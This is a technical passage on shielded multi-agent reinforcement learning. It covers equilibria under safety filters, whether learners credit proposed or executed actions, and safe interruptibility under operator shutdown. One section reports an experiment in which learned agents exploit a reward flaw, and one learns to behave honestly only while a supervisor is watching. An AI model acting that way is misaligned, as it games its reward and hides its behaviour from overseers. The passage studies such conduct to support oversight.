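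On a real robot, the shield-trained policy scored in 7 of 10 attacks against a human and defended successfully in 7 of 10 rounds. The best baseline succeeded in 5 attacks and 6 defences. With ten rounds per role, the defensive difference could easily be due to chance.

### Does the game have to be zero-sum?

The chain of equalities doesn't depend on the players' rewards cancelling out, so it holds for any number of players with any rewards, as long as each player has its own perfect filter. The converse also holds. An equilibrium among safe policies remains an equilibrium when the players propose those same policies in the filtered game, because whatever a player tries instead, its filter executes something safe.

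Finding an equilibrium is less useful without the zero-sum assumption. In a zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same payoff, and a policy from any of them guarantees that payoff. In a cooperative game, some equilibria are much better than others. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which two agents earn a shared reward $K$ if both choose action 1, lose $P$ if only one does and earn 0 if neither does. When neither chooses action 1, neither gains by switching alone, so this is also an equilibrium, with a reward of 0 instead of $K$.

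Restricting a team to safe policies can also rule out most useful behaviour. At the gap, worst-case per-agent shields make both drones wait every time, so they earn no reward. The theorem still holds because it compares the drones only with policies that also wait.

### Where a joint shield breaks the argument

A joint shield does not change the drones' best total, which at the gap is 14 with or without the shield. If one program observed everything and chose for both drones, they would count as a single agent, and the theorem of Oh and colleagues would apply.

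When the drones learn separately, the first equality in the chain fails because it requires player 2's executed behaviour to stay the same when player 1 changes its proposal, and a joint shield does not guarantee that.

Suppose the operator would rather keep both drones back, and sets each drone's reward to 11 when both wait. Everything else stays the same, including the shield, which still changes only (GO, GO).

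| With the shield | B proposes GO | B proposes WAIT |
|---|---|---|
| **A proposes GO** | 10, 4 | 10, 4 |
| **A proposes WAIT** | 4, 10 | 11, 11 |

Without a shield, WAIT is better for each drone whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to wait. With the shield, (GO, GO) is also an equilibrium. A earns 10 but would earn 4 if it switched to WAIT, because B's proposal would then take effect, and B earns 4 whichever action it proposes. But the shield executes (GO, WAIT), which is not an equilibrium of the original game, because if B waits, A earns 11 by waiting too. So the theorem's conclusion fails even though the shield is least-restrictive.

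Learners can end up in this trap. Under the replicator equation, if both drones start by proposing GO with probability one half, A's probability goes to 1 and B's settles near 0.42. A then earns 10 and B earns 4, when each could have earned 11.

The trap depends on separate rewards. If each drone received the team's total, A would always get 14 for GO and either 14 or 22 for WAIT, so it would have no reason to prefer GO. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* also proves that the best joint policy of a team with one shared reward is always an equilibrium. So if every agent in such a team sees the full state, a least-restrictive joint shield keeps the best safe behaviour as an equilibrium, though it may add worse equilibria.

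A joint shield can also remove equilibria. When one agent's safe options depend on what the others do, the relevant equilibrium is the generalized Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own behaviour while keeping the joint action safe. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) presents a training method for cooperative teams that provably reaches one. With the original payoffs, the gap example has two such equilibria in which one drone always flies and the other always waits. Of these, the tie-break rule leaves only the one in which A flies, because A can now claim the gap by proposing GO.

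A joint shield sometimes makes better behaviour possible. Suppose A carries a parcel on only some trips, and only A knows which. The team does best if A passes when it has a parcel and B passes when it doesn't. Without a shield, B has to choose before it knows what A will do, so no pair of separate policies can do this safely. With the shield, A proposes GO only when it has a parcel, B always proposes GO, and the shield blocks B exactly when A proposes GO. When team members know different things, "the best safe policy" can therefore be too low a benchmark for what they can achieve with a shield.

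### Which equilibrium will the agents find?

Proving that an equilibrium carries over does not show that learners will reach it. Independent proximal policy optimization, which Wu and colleagues used, is not generally guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium with neural networks, according to *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Independent Q-learning also lacks this guarantee.

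Convergence is harder when a game has several equilibria. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts a 2003 experiment by Hu and Wellman with Nash-Q, an algorithm that computes an equilibrium at every step. Nash-Q converged in every trial on a grid game with one set of equilibrium values, but in only 68 to 90% of trials on a game with three. Independent Q-learning converged in 20% of trials on the first game.

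Independent learners that explore often settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, roughly the better bet for an agent unsure of its partner. This is why the unshielded learners in the stag hunt ended up hunting hares. A shield changes which action is the better bet. At the original gap, it removes the −100 that made GO risky, so both drones learn to propose GO. In the version that gives a reward of 11 for waiting, the same change draws A away from the better outcome.

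Chatterji and Acar use this effect on purpose and describe their shields as a way to select equilibria. Besides the shield that ruled out hares, they wrote one that steers agents towards the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium, in which each agent hunts the stag just often enough to leave its partner indifferent between hunting stag and hunting hare. In both cases the designer had to know in advance which equilibrium the agents should play.

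Agents from two teams that each reach a good equilibrium may still fail to coordinate when paired. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes two agents that score 1 for sending matching symbols. If one training run settles on the first symbol and another on the second, a pair with one agent from each run scores 0.

### Imperfect and over-cautious shields

Both theorems assume a perfect filter, which neither experiment had. For a single agent, the proof of Oh and colleagues still works if the shield blocks some safe actions, but the benchmark drops to the best policy the shield allows. If the car's shield also blocked moving right, the car could earn no more than 2. Blocking extra actions can never raise a single agent's best return.

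In a game, a shield can raise the reward the agents actually earn. The shield that ruled out hares blocked a harmless action and doubled both agents' reward. A shield can also do harm, because an equilibrium among the allowed policies may leave a player vulnerable to an opponent who uses a safe action that the shield would have blocked.

Recent single-agent work bounds this damage. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield from sampled data instead of a known model. It estimates a range for each transition probability and allows only policies that stay safe under the worst values in those ranges. With high confidence, the shield keeps the agent within the permitted risk. As samples accumulate, the ranges narrow and the shield blocks less, and returns in the experiments recovered accordingly.

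*ProSh* (2025) gives bounds for a shield that relies on a learned safety critic with a worst-case error of $\Delta$. If the designer allows an expected safety cost of $d$, a shielded learner can match the best policy within that budget by starting with a larger budget of $d + 2\Delta$. Its true cost then stays below $d + 2\Delta + \Delta/(1-\gamma_c)$, where $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. The last term can be large. With $\gamma_c = 0.99$, an error of 0.01 allows an extra cost of about 1.

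These bounds assume that no other agent in the environment is learning. In a game, an error in one player's shield also changes which policies work best for the others. Wu and colleagues say it is an open question whether approximate equilibrium can be guaranteed when shields are imperfect. Their learned shield let violations through in about a tenth of the symmetric matches.

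## Should agents learn from the action they proposed or the one executed?

The optimality theorems describe the filtered game, in which an agent's moves are its proposals. A learner plays that game only if it credits each reward to the action it proposed, but some published methods credit the executed action instead.

### What a learner can store

Take one learner that proposes $a$ and sees the shield execute $\bar a$. The reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ both follow from $\bar a$. Krasowski and colleagues, who surveyed the field in 2022, distinguish four ways to record such a step:

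- the proposed action with the reward, $(s, a, r, s')$;
- the proposed action with a penalty $c < 0$ added to the reward, $(s, a, r + c, s')$;
- the executed action with the reward, $(s, \bar a, r, s')$;
- two records, $(s, \bar a, r, s')$ for the executed action and $(s, a, r + c, s')$ for the proposed one.

Q-learning treats them all alike. From any record $(s, x, r, s')$ it makes the update

$$Q(s, x) \leftarrow Q(s, x) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{x'} Q(s', x') - Q(s, x)\,\big],$$

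where $\alpha$ is the step size. The label $x$ determines what the resulting number means. If $x$ is the proposal, $Q(s, a)$ estimates the return from proposing $a$ with the shield on, so an unsafe action takes the value of its replacement. A penalty lowers that value by the discounted sum of all the penalties the agent can expect from then on. If $x$ is the executed action, $Q(s, \bar a)$ estimates the return from carrying $\bar a$ out, and unsafe actions never receive an update at all.

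Alshiekh and colleagues proposed a version of the double record in 2017. They always credit the reward to the executed action, and they give the blocked proposal either the same reward or a punishment. If it gets the same reward, the learned policy can include unsafe actions, which does no harm while the shield is on. Punishment doesn't guarantee that the policy drops them, so the shield has to stay on after training either way. If the agent submits a ranked list, every blocked action gets its own update, so a list of three can produce four updates from one step when all three are blocked and the shield executes a different action.

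A designer could also discard the overridden steps, but this skews the sample. Of the 17 general-purpose replacement and projection methods that Krasowski and colleagues list, six store the proposed action with a penalty, five store the proposed action alone, and two store the executed action. The other four fit none of these categories.

### One learner that stores executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, analyzed a single learner whose actions something else can change. Their model adds to the ordinary decision process a function that gives the probability that action $a$ reaches the environment in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. This function can represent shields, human supervisors and damaged motors. They proved that Q-learning on executed actions converges to the optimal values of the environment without the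 interference, provided that every action keeps reaching the environment in every state. The learner therefore ends up proposing the actions that would be best if nothing changed them.

A shield breaks that condition because it never lets an unsafe action run, so the estimates for unsafe actions keep their initial values. In the earlier car example, the shield replaces an unsafe hard left with a gentle left worth 2, while moving right is worth 6. Subtracting 10 from every reward makes the two safe actions worth −8 and −4. If all estimates start at 0, the estimate for hard left stays at 0, so hard left always looks like the best action and earns the car −8 every time.

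The remedy is to restrict both the learner's choice of action and the maximum in its update to safe actions. Krasowski and colleagues give this update for deep Q-networks with action masking. The estimate for $\bar a$ is then of the return from executing $\bar a$ and choosing only safe actions afterwards.

Sarsa, an on-policy relative of Q-learning, replaces the maximum in the update with the value of the next action. Under interference, that can be either the action the policy would choose or the one that reaches the environment. Langlois and Everitt show that Sarsa ignores the interference, as Q-learning does, if the update uses the action the policy would choose. If it uses the executed action instead, Sarsa accounts for interference at later steps but not at the current one, and in some environments it has no stable solution.

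They tested this in a small environment where an agent does a task either in simulation or in reality. In simulation, honest work earns 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, honest work earns 2 and exploiting the flaw earns 3. Whenever the agent enters reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the policy exploits the simulation, the supervisor aborts the run and the agent receives −3. In 10% of runs, the agent ends up in the setting it did not choose.

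In all 100 training runs, Q-learning chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw in both simulation and reality, which, given the payoffs, averages −2.6 a run. Sarsa with executed next actions chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there, scoring 0.6. An evolution strategy, which searches directly for high-scoring policies, learned to avoid exploiting the flaw in simulation but exploit it in reality, scoring 2.7. Langlois and Everitt call the Q-learner arguably preferable to the evolution strategy, despite its low score, because its behaviour exposes the flaw to the supervisor.

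In a second test, an agent can drink whisky for a small reward, after which random actions often replace its own. Q-learning learned to drink when trained on the executed actions. Langlois and Everitt point out that if the agent recorded its proposed actions instead, the randomness would count as part of the environment, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky.

### The same record at the gap

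Let drones A and B each propose GO in 90% of encounters. The four combinations then occur this often:

| A proposes | B proposes | Share of encounters | B executes | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GO | GO | 81% | WAIT | 4 |
| GO | WAIT | 9% | WAIT | 4 |
| WAIT | GO | 9% | GO | 10 |
| WAIT | WAIT | 1% | WAIT | 0 |

If B stores its proposals, its estimate for GO averages the first and third rows, which gives $(81 \times 4 + 9 \times 10)/90 = 4.6$. Its estimate for WAIT is $(9 \times 4 + 1 \times 0)/10 = 3.6$. These are the correct values in the filtered game.

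If B stores executed actions, only the third row remains under GO, and the estimate is 10. The encounters in which B proposed GO and lost, 81% of the total, are now recorded under WAIT, which averages $360/91 \approx 3.96$. The GO estimate has selection bias because B's records of GO contain only the encounters in which A left the gap free, so it stays at 10 even if A claims the gap 99% of the time.

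Without the shield, B's GO is worth $0.1 \times 10 - 0.9 \times 100 = -89$, which also differs from 10. The theorem of Langlois and Everitt might lead a designer to expect the two values to match, but it doesn't apply here. B keeps executing both of its actions, so the theorem's condition seems to hold. However, the theorem also assumes that once the executed action is known, the reward doesn't depend on what caused the interference. Here A's proposal decides both whether the shield overrides B and how much B earns.

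In general, let A propose GO with probability $p$ and B with probability $q$. Then B's estimates settle at:

| B stores | GO | WAIT |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | $10 - 6p$ | $4p$ |
| Executed action | $10$ | $4p / (1 - q(1-p))$ |

The estimate for WAIT in the second row depends on $q$. It rises as B tries to go more often, although B's behavior doesn't affect the reward for waiting.

The bias doesn't change B's behavior at the gap, because GO has the higher estimate whichever action is stored. It matters once B has a better alternative, such as a detour that earns 6 whatever A does. If B learns from the actions it proposed, it estimates GO at 4.6 and learns to take the detour. If it learns from the executed actions, it estimates GO at 10 and keeps proposing it, earning 4.6 on average. The estimate stays too high because whenever the shield replaces GO with WAIT, the low reward is recorded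 under WAIT.

The other records from the survey and from Alshiekh and colleagues give further estimates. The penalty of 1 used here comes from ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' corridor example.

| What B stores after an override | GO | WAIT |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Proposed action, reward lowered by 1 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Executed action | 10 | 3.96 |
| Both, with the same reward | 4.6 | 3.96 |
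| Both, reward for the proposed action lowered by 1 | 3.7 | 3.96 |
| Both, −1 in place of the reward for the proposed action | 0.1 | 3.96 |

If B stores both the proposed and the executed action with the same reward, GO keeps its correct value and only WAIT's value is inflated. The same penalty leaves GO ahead if B stores only proposals, but puts WAIT ahead if B stores both actions.

Neither single-agent safeguard carries over to independent learners. The restricted maximum needs a list of safe actions for the next state, but whether GO is safe for B depends on what A chooses. The convergence argument of Alshiekh and colleagues requires the shield to pick replacements from a fixed probability distribution, but from B's side, the probability that the shield replaces GO with WAIT is $p$, which changes as A learns.

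### A centralized critic trained on executed actions

The bias comes from averaging over A's hidden choice. A centralized critic takes that choice as an input, so it can learn from stored executed joint actions without bias. For B, it learns values of 4 for (GO, WAIT), 10 for (WAIT, GO) and 0 for (WAIT, WAIT), the same as in the game without a shield. The stored records also remain valid, because the reward and the transition depend only on the executed joint action.

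The critic also pools data well, because the 90% of encounters in which A flies all update one entry, (GO, WAIT), whereas a critic trained on proposals would split them between two entries.

But there are no data for (GO, GO), and a neural network will output a value for it anyway. Suppose the critic adds up a contribution from each drone. For B, A's GO contributes 4 and B's GO contributes 10, which fits all three known entries exactly. The critic then gives (GO, GO) a value of 14 for B, the highest in the table, and 14 for A as well. Without the shield, the true value is −100 for both.

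The number does damage if anything asks for it, and a critic's training target can. In a game that lasts more than one step, the critic for agent $i$ learns towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next joint action. The agents' policies supply that action as a set of proposals, which must go through the shield before the critic sees them:

$$y^i = r^i + \gamma\, Q^i\big(s',\, \sigma(s', a'^1, \dots, a'^n)\big), \qquad a'^j \sim \pi^j(\cdot \mid s').$$

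Markgraf and colleagues state this requirement for one learner. In a team, all agents' proposals must pass through the joint shield together, with the same tie-break rule as in operation. If the safety rule depends on the past, the replay buffer must also hold the shield's memory. If the proposals skip the shield, 81% of the next actions in the example are (GO, GO), and the additive critic would value B's arrival at the gap at 12.6, although B earns 4.5 there on average.

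The shield has to be applied in the policy update as well as in the target, because the policy update also uses the critic. With the shield in the target alone, the team would resemble the Sarsa variant that accounts for interference at later steps but not at the current one. When a drone's policy is updated, its new proposal has to pass through the shield, together with its teammates' proposals from that step, before the critic evaluates the result.

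Using teammates' executed actions gives the wrong values here. Many methods update A's policy by taking a stored step, replacing A's action with a new one, keeping B's stored action and evaluating the pair with the critic. Suppose the stored step is (GO, WAIT), from the proposals (GO, GO). If A considers WAIT instead, the method evaluates (WAIT, WAIT), which is worth 0 to A. But B proposed GO, so B would have flown and A would have earned 4. Passing (WAIT, WAIT) through the shield doesn't help, because the pair is safe and the shield leaves it unchanged. In the 90% example, this method values A's WAIT at $0.09 \times 4 = 0.36$, when its true value is 3.6.

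This kind of error can reverse an agent's choice. Suppose each drone at the gap earns 11 when both wait. If A's estimate uses B's executed actions, waiting looks worth $0.09 \times 4 + 0.91 \times 11 \approx 10.4$ to A, slightly more than the 10 it gets for going. If the estimate uses B's proposals, waiting is worth 4.7. A team that wants a critic on executed actions should therefore keep both joint actions in the buffer, which adds one number per agent per step when actions are discrete. The critic learns from the executed joint action, and the policy updates start from the proposed one.

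### Modelling teammates from what they executed

A MADDPG agent that models its teammates from executed actions attributes the shield's behaviour to them. In the 90% example, A sees B go only 9% of the time, so a reckless teammate looks cautious.

Such a model is wrong about both B's intentions and how B's actions relate to A's. In the executed actions, B never goes when A goes, and goes 90% of the time when A waits. A model that predicts B from the state alone applies B's overall rate of 9% to both cases. It therefore expects (GO, GO) in 8.1% of encounters, and the critic has to estimate the value of that pair without data because it never reaches the environment. Sending the predicted pairs through the shield removes the collisions, but the model still expects B to go 9% of the time instead of 90% when A waits, so A values its arrival at the gap at 9.04 instead of 9.36.

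The error is small because the shield protects A from the consequences of misjudging B. If A used the same model to judge what would happen without a shield, it would estimate the value of GO as $0.91 \times 10 - 0.09 \times 100 = 0.1$, when the true value is −89. A model trained on proposals, with the shield applied afterwards, gets both values right.

### Why PPO needs the proposal

For on-policy methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), the basic estimate of how to change the policy in a game of one step is

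$$g = \mathbb{E}\big[(r - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $b$ is a baseline, usually a learned estimate of what the state is worth. The formula assumes that $a$ came from $\pi_\theta$. In that case $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero, so the baseline reduces noise without changing the average direction.

Let $\theta$ be B's log-odds of proposing GO. At 90%, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is 0.1 for GO and −0.9 for WAIT. With proposals stored, B's average step is

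$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times (4.6 - b) \;-\; 0.1 \times 0.9 \times (3.6 - b) = 0.09,$$

a small push towards GO, whatever the baseline. With executed actions stored, the records contain WAIT 91% of the time, although the policy chose it 10% of the time, and the average step becomes

$$0.09 \times 0.1 \times (10 - b) \;-\; 0.91 \times 0.9 \times (3.96 - b) \approx -3.15 + 0.81\,b.$$

The direction of B's update now depends on the baseline. At $b = 4.5$, B's true average reward, the push towards GO is more than five times too strong. At $b = 3$, the same data push B towards WAIT. A value estimate that starts near 0 would therefore push B towards WAIT at first, then towards GO once the estimate passed about 3.9.

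The correct estimate pairs the reward from the executed action with the log-probability of the proposed one. According to Markgraf and colleagues, Gros and colleagues proved in 2020 that this pairing is unbiased for a projection shield. Markgraf and colleagues also show that learners whose critic estimates only the value of a state, such as A2C, a simpler relative of PPO, make identical updates whether the designer treats the shield as part of the environment or as part of the policy. Their critic takes no action as input, so only the policy update uses an action, and it uses the proposed one.

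Off-policy methods can learn from actions that the policy didn't choose, so they can use either the proposed or the executed action as the label, as long as the rest of the update matches. A critic trained on proposed actions needs unshielded proposals in its targets, and a critic trained on executed actions needs shielded ones. The choice is less free for an independent learner in a team, because using the executed action gave B an estimate of 10.

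### Many proposals, one executed action

Storing the right label doesn't guarantee that the policy can learn from it, because learning can still stall where many proposals share one executed action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. How it stalls depends on the label. Suppose a shield limits a drone's speed to 1 and the policy proposes 3. Methods such as TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy, follow the gradient

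$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)\, \nabla_a Q(s, a)\big].$$

If the critic takes proposals, $Q$ is flat at $a = 3$. If it takes executed actions, the gradient has to pass back through the shield, $\sigma(a) = \min(a, 1)$, whose slope at 3 is also zero. With an exact critic, the policy gets no gradient either way. A critic on proposals still has an advantage, because a learned critic is never perfectly flat and its errors can give the policy some slope to follow, whereas the shield's slope at 3 is always exactly zero.

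Stochastic policies can get stuck too. If all the speeds a policy samples are above 1, they all get the same reward, so learning favours none of them. The policy needs to sample a speed below the limit occasionally to learn that slower speeds have different results.

In a team, a joint shield can give a policy a gradient that doesn't lead to useful behavior. Suppose the drones choose speeds $a$ and $b$ under the rule $a + b \le 1$, and the shield executes the nearest safe pair. Proposals of 1 and 1 become 0.5 and 0.5. If A raises its proposal to 1.2, the shield executes 0.6 and 0.4. A's speed rises by half the increase in its proposal, and B's speed falls by the same amount.

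If each drone earns more by flying faster, both learn to propose higher speeds. But when both propose 1.2, the shield still executes 0.5 for each. The proposals keep climbing until they reach the drones' top speeds, while the executed speeds stay the same. If both drones instead receive a reward that depends only on their combined speed, a higher proposal from one drone raises its own executed speed and lowers the other's by the same amount. The reward doesn't change, so neither drone has a gradient to follow.

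### What the benchmarks found

In their 2022 benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues also compared the four records on the quadrotor task, with ten training runs for each of five algorithms, including TD3, PPO and deep Q-networks. Recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest overrides, both for a shield that substitutes a random safe action and for one that projects the proposal onto the nearest safe action. It also outperformed the average of the unshielded learners.

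Results for the other records depended on the shield. Proposals without a penalty worked much worse with projection than with random replacement. Storing the executed action, alone or alongside the proposal, helped with projection but hurt with random replacement. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that a random replacement lies further from what the policy would have chosen, so the record resembles the policy's own behaviour less. The effect was strongest for PPO, as expected from the calculation for B. They recommend recording the proposal with a penalty where possible, and the executed action only with off-policy methods.

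The penalty may have succeeded partly because of the task. A quadrotor rewarded for staying near one point gains little from unsafe actions, so the penalty and the reward encourage the same behavior. Krasowski and colleagues warn that the penalty may need more careful tuning on other tasks, or could fail altogether.

Markgraf and colleagues (2025) tested penalties with A2C on four tasks. The penalties made A2C much better on the pendulum and the quadrotor, and a little better on a heating task that trades comfort against electricity cost. They made it slightly worse on a task where the shortest path to the goal runs close to obstacles.

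With TD3 and no penalty, training the critic on proposed actions worked clearly better than passing gradients through the shield on three of the four tasks, and about equally well on the pendulum. Several runs that passed gradients through the shield never converged. Adding either a loss for the distance between the proposed and executed actions or a second critic that predicts future penalties fixed most of these problems. On each task, at least one of these improved versions matched or beat the critic trained on proposed actions with a penalty. They took 3 to 12 times as long to train because they differentiate through an optimization problem at every step.

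These experiments all involve a single agent, and in that setting storing executed actions can be unbiased. A team of independent off-policy learners meets the condition Krasowski and colleagues set for storing executed actions, but B would still learn that GO is worth 10.

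## Can agents learn as if the overrides had not happened?

Crediting rewards to the executed action suits a designer who wants an agent to learn its task as if nobody had stepped in. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, call such an agent safely interruptible. They considered interruptions by a human operator. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so the trip earns nothing. Trips outside therefore average 0.5, and the robot learns to stay in and sort, although the operator still wants the boxes fetched.

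### One agent and a stop button

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy and leave the environment as it was. When the environment is an ordinary decision process, the agent's behaviour under interruptions is

$$\mathrm{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t\, I(s)\, \pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t\, I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s).$$

Here $I(s)$ indicates whether state $s$ calls for an interruption, $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ is the policy the operator imposes (for instance, stop moving), and $\theta_t$ is the probability that the interruption takes effect at step $t$. The imposed action looks to the learner like its own choice.

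The agent is safely interruptible if its own policy $\pi$, trained under interruptions, comes to choose the actions that would be best if no interruption ever happened again. This has to hold for every $I$ and every $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$, with $\theta_t$ rising towards 1. $\theta_t$ can't start at 1, because an operator who always stops the robot at a door keeps it from learning what is behind the door. One schedule that works is $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log t$. With this schedule, the agent ignores about 11% of interruptions at step 10,000 and 7% at step one million.

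Q-learning can learn as if the overrides had not happened, without modification, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. Its update uses the best next action, which interruptions don't change. Sarsa cannot, because it learns the value of the behaviour it follows, including interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong show this with two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second state. In the second state, it can keep earning 1, but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and always staying is worth 1.8. When interruptions take effect at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in the first state, where it isn't interrupted.

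Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by drawing the next action in its update from the agent's own policy. Langlois and Everitt later found that this variant ignores interference. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker, averaged guarantee for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic computable environment, though no computer could run it. They leave open whether policy-search methods, the family that includes PPO, can easily be made safely interruptible.

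### Learning from a teammate's interruptions

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) shows that a guarantee about how each agent handles its own interruptions is not enough for a team. Two self-driving cars follow each other down a narrow road, Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Adam sometimes takes the wheel and brakes, which slows both cars, but he never does so when Bob's car is close, for fear of a crash. Bob's car learns to tailgate, since it receives only a small penalty for following too closely and Adam stops braking. The guarantee would not have prevented this, because nobody ever interrupted Bob's car.

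The single-agent definition also refers to the best policy, and in a team no agent has one independently of what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore put the requirement on the learning updates. A system has dynamic safe interruptibility if, for every $I$ and every $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$, it meets two conditions:

- some schedule with $\theta_t \to 1$ still lets every action occur infinitely often in every state;
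- each agent's update has the same distribution whatever $\theta$ is, given the state, the action it records and all agents' current Q-values:

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t, \dots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t, \theta\big) = \mathbb{P}\big(Q^{(i)}_{t+1} \mid Q^{(1)}_t, \dots, Q^{(m)}_t, s_t, a_t\big).$$

This guarantee applies to single updates. Interruptions can still make some actions occur more often than others, and El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias the team towards one equilibrium in a game with several.

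Joint-action learners, which keep a value for every combination of the team's actions, meet the definition under mild conditions. Each agent must see what all the others actually did, exploration must continue, and the update rule must be "neutral", meaning that neither the rule nor the recorded data depends on $\theta$ given the state, joint action and Q-values. Q-learning is neutral, but ordinary Sarsa isn't. The proof works because interruptions affect which entries get updated but not what the updates contain, which is also why a centralized critic can learn from executed actions without bias.

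The guarantee covers the values but not how agents use them to act. If an agent predicts its teammates from their past behaviour, as MADDPG agents can, the interruptions still affect its actions through those predictions. El Mhamdi and colleagues say the definition would then have to cover whatever the policy depends on.

For independent learners the same conditions aren't enough, and a game with one state proves it. Agents $a$ and $b$ each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Interruptions force $a$ to play 0 and $b$ to play 1. Each agent explores at random with probability $\varepsilon$, and $b$ currently rates 1 above 0. When $a$ plays 0, it earns 1 only if $b$ escapes interruption and then happens to explore its way to 0, which has probability

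$$\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(1 - \theta_t).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that chance is 5% without interruptions and 0.5% when they take effect nine times in ten. If $b$ preferred 0 instead, the same interruptions would cut $a$'s chance from 95% to 9.5%. Agent $a$ can't see what $b$ did, so its estimate of its own action's value includes the effect of $b$'s interruptions.

### Discarding the interrupted steps

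El Mhamdi and colleagues restore the guarantee by having all agents discard the data from any step in which one of them was interrupted. After every step, each agent receives a signal indicating whether this happened. Independent learners then meet the definition if they use a neutral update rule and continue exploring.

Suppose the gap has no shield, both drones propose GO in 90% of encounters, and an operator holds B back in a random 30% of encounters, decided before either drone chooses. B then flies in 63% of encounters, so A's average reward for GO is $10 - 110 \times 0.63 = -59.3$. If A excludes the encounters in which the operator held B back from its learning data, the rest are a fair sample and the average returns to −89, its value without interruptions. A needs the signal that B was held back to do this, because the operator never interrupts A itself.

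The sample is fair only because the operator decided without regard to the drones' choices. The model of El Mhamdi and colleagues includes this condition, since each agent receives its stop signal before it chooses an action and has an interruption scheme independent of the others'. An interruption may depend on the state, as Adam's braking depends on how close Bob's car is, but not on what teammates choose at that moment. The last step of the proof relies on this condition, because it assumes that teammates choose each action as often on uninterrupted time steps as they would if nobody were ever interrupted.

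A joint shield violates that assumption because its decision depends on the agents' proposals. Whenever B proposes GO and the shield does not intervene, A must have proposed WAIT. A per-agent shield also violates it, because its decision depends on its own agent's proposal. After the deletions, the teammates learn from a sample in which that agent proposed only safe actions.

El Mhamdi and colleagues warn in their appendix that if interruptions "can happen in any way", deletion distorts the game. For example, deleting every step that ends in a particular state makes that state look unreachable. Their paper and Orseau and Armstrong's both point to a worked example published online, *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*. An agent chooses between action $a$, which leads to a state worth 1/3 on average, and action $b$, worth 1/2. After $a$, some episodes pass through a state where an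 interruption always occurs, and the designer deletes those episodes. The remaining episodes make $a$ look worth 2/3, so the agent switches to $a$ and is interrupted more often than before.

### Drone B with the overridden steps removed

If the shield is active again and B discards every step on which it was overridden, B loses 81% of encounters, because both drones still propose GO 90% of the time. In the remaining data, B's average reward for proposing WAIT is 3.6, which is correct. But the only remaining encounters in which B proposed GO are those in which A waited, and each of these earned a reward of 10.

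| If A proposes GO with probability | 50% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's GO is worth, with the shield on | 7 | 4.6 | 4.06 |
| B's GO would be worth, without a shield | −45 | −89 | −98.9 |
| B's estimate if it discards overridden steps | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The estimate stays at 10 no matter how often A goes, because the discarded steps are exactly those on which GO was a bad choice. This value is wrong for the game both with and without the shield, and it makes B skip the detour, which is worth 6, just as storing executed actions did.

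Letting the shield fail occasionally, similar to setting $\theta_t < 1$, doesn't correct the estimate, and it requires drones to crash while learning. Suppose the shield lets one clash in ten through. The remaining records of GO then include some collisions, and at $p = 0.9$ B's estimate becomes $(0.1 \times 10 - 0.09 \times 100)/0.19 \approx -42$, still far from −89. The paper containing the deletion example reports the same problem for interruption probabilities that are constant and close to 1.

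Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) discard less in *SafeExplorer*. They train a simulated robot with PPO while a separate recovery controller takes over whenever the robot leaves a safe region. The policy update skips the choices made during a takeover but keeps the rewards earned then, so earlier choices that led to the takeover still get credit or blame for the result. They prove that the resulting policy gradient is unbiased for the return the robot gets with the controller in place. The proof requires the takeover to depend only on the state, so that the policy's own choice has no effect during a takeover.

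At the gap, B's choice does have an effect, because proposing GO is what triggers the override. If B's PPO update skips the overridden steps, its average step at 90% becomes

$$0.09 \times 0.1 \times (10 - b) - 0.1 \times 0.9 \times (3.6 - b) = -0.234 + 0.081\,b,$$

where $b$ is the baseline. The correct step is 0.09 whatever the baseline. With a baseline of 0, skipping pushes B towards WAIT, and with B's true average reward of 4.5 it pushes towards GO about 45% too hard. The two agree only at $b = 4$, the reward B earns when the shield overrides it.

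### Should overrides leave a trace?

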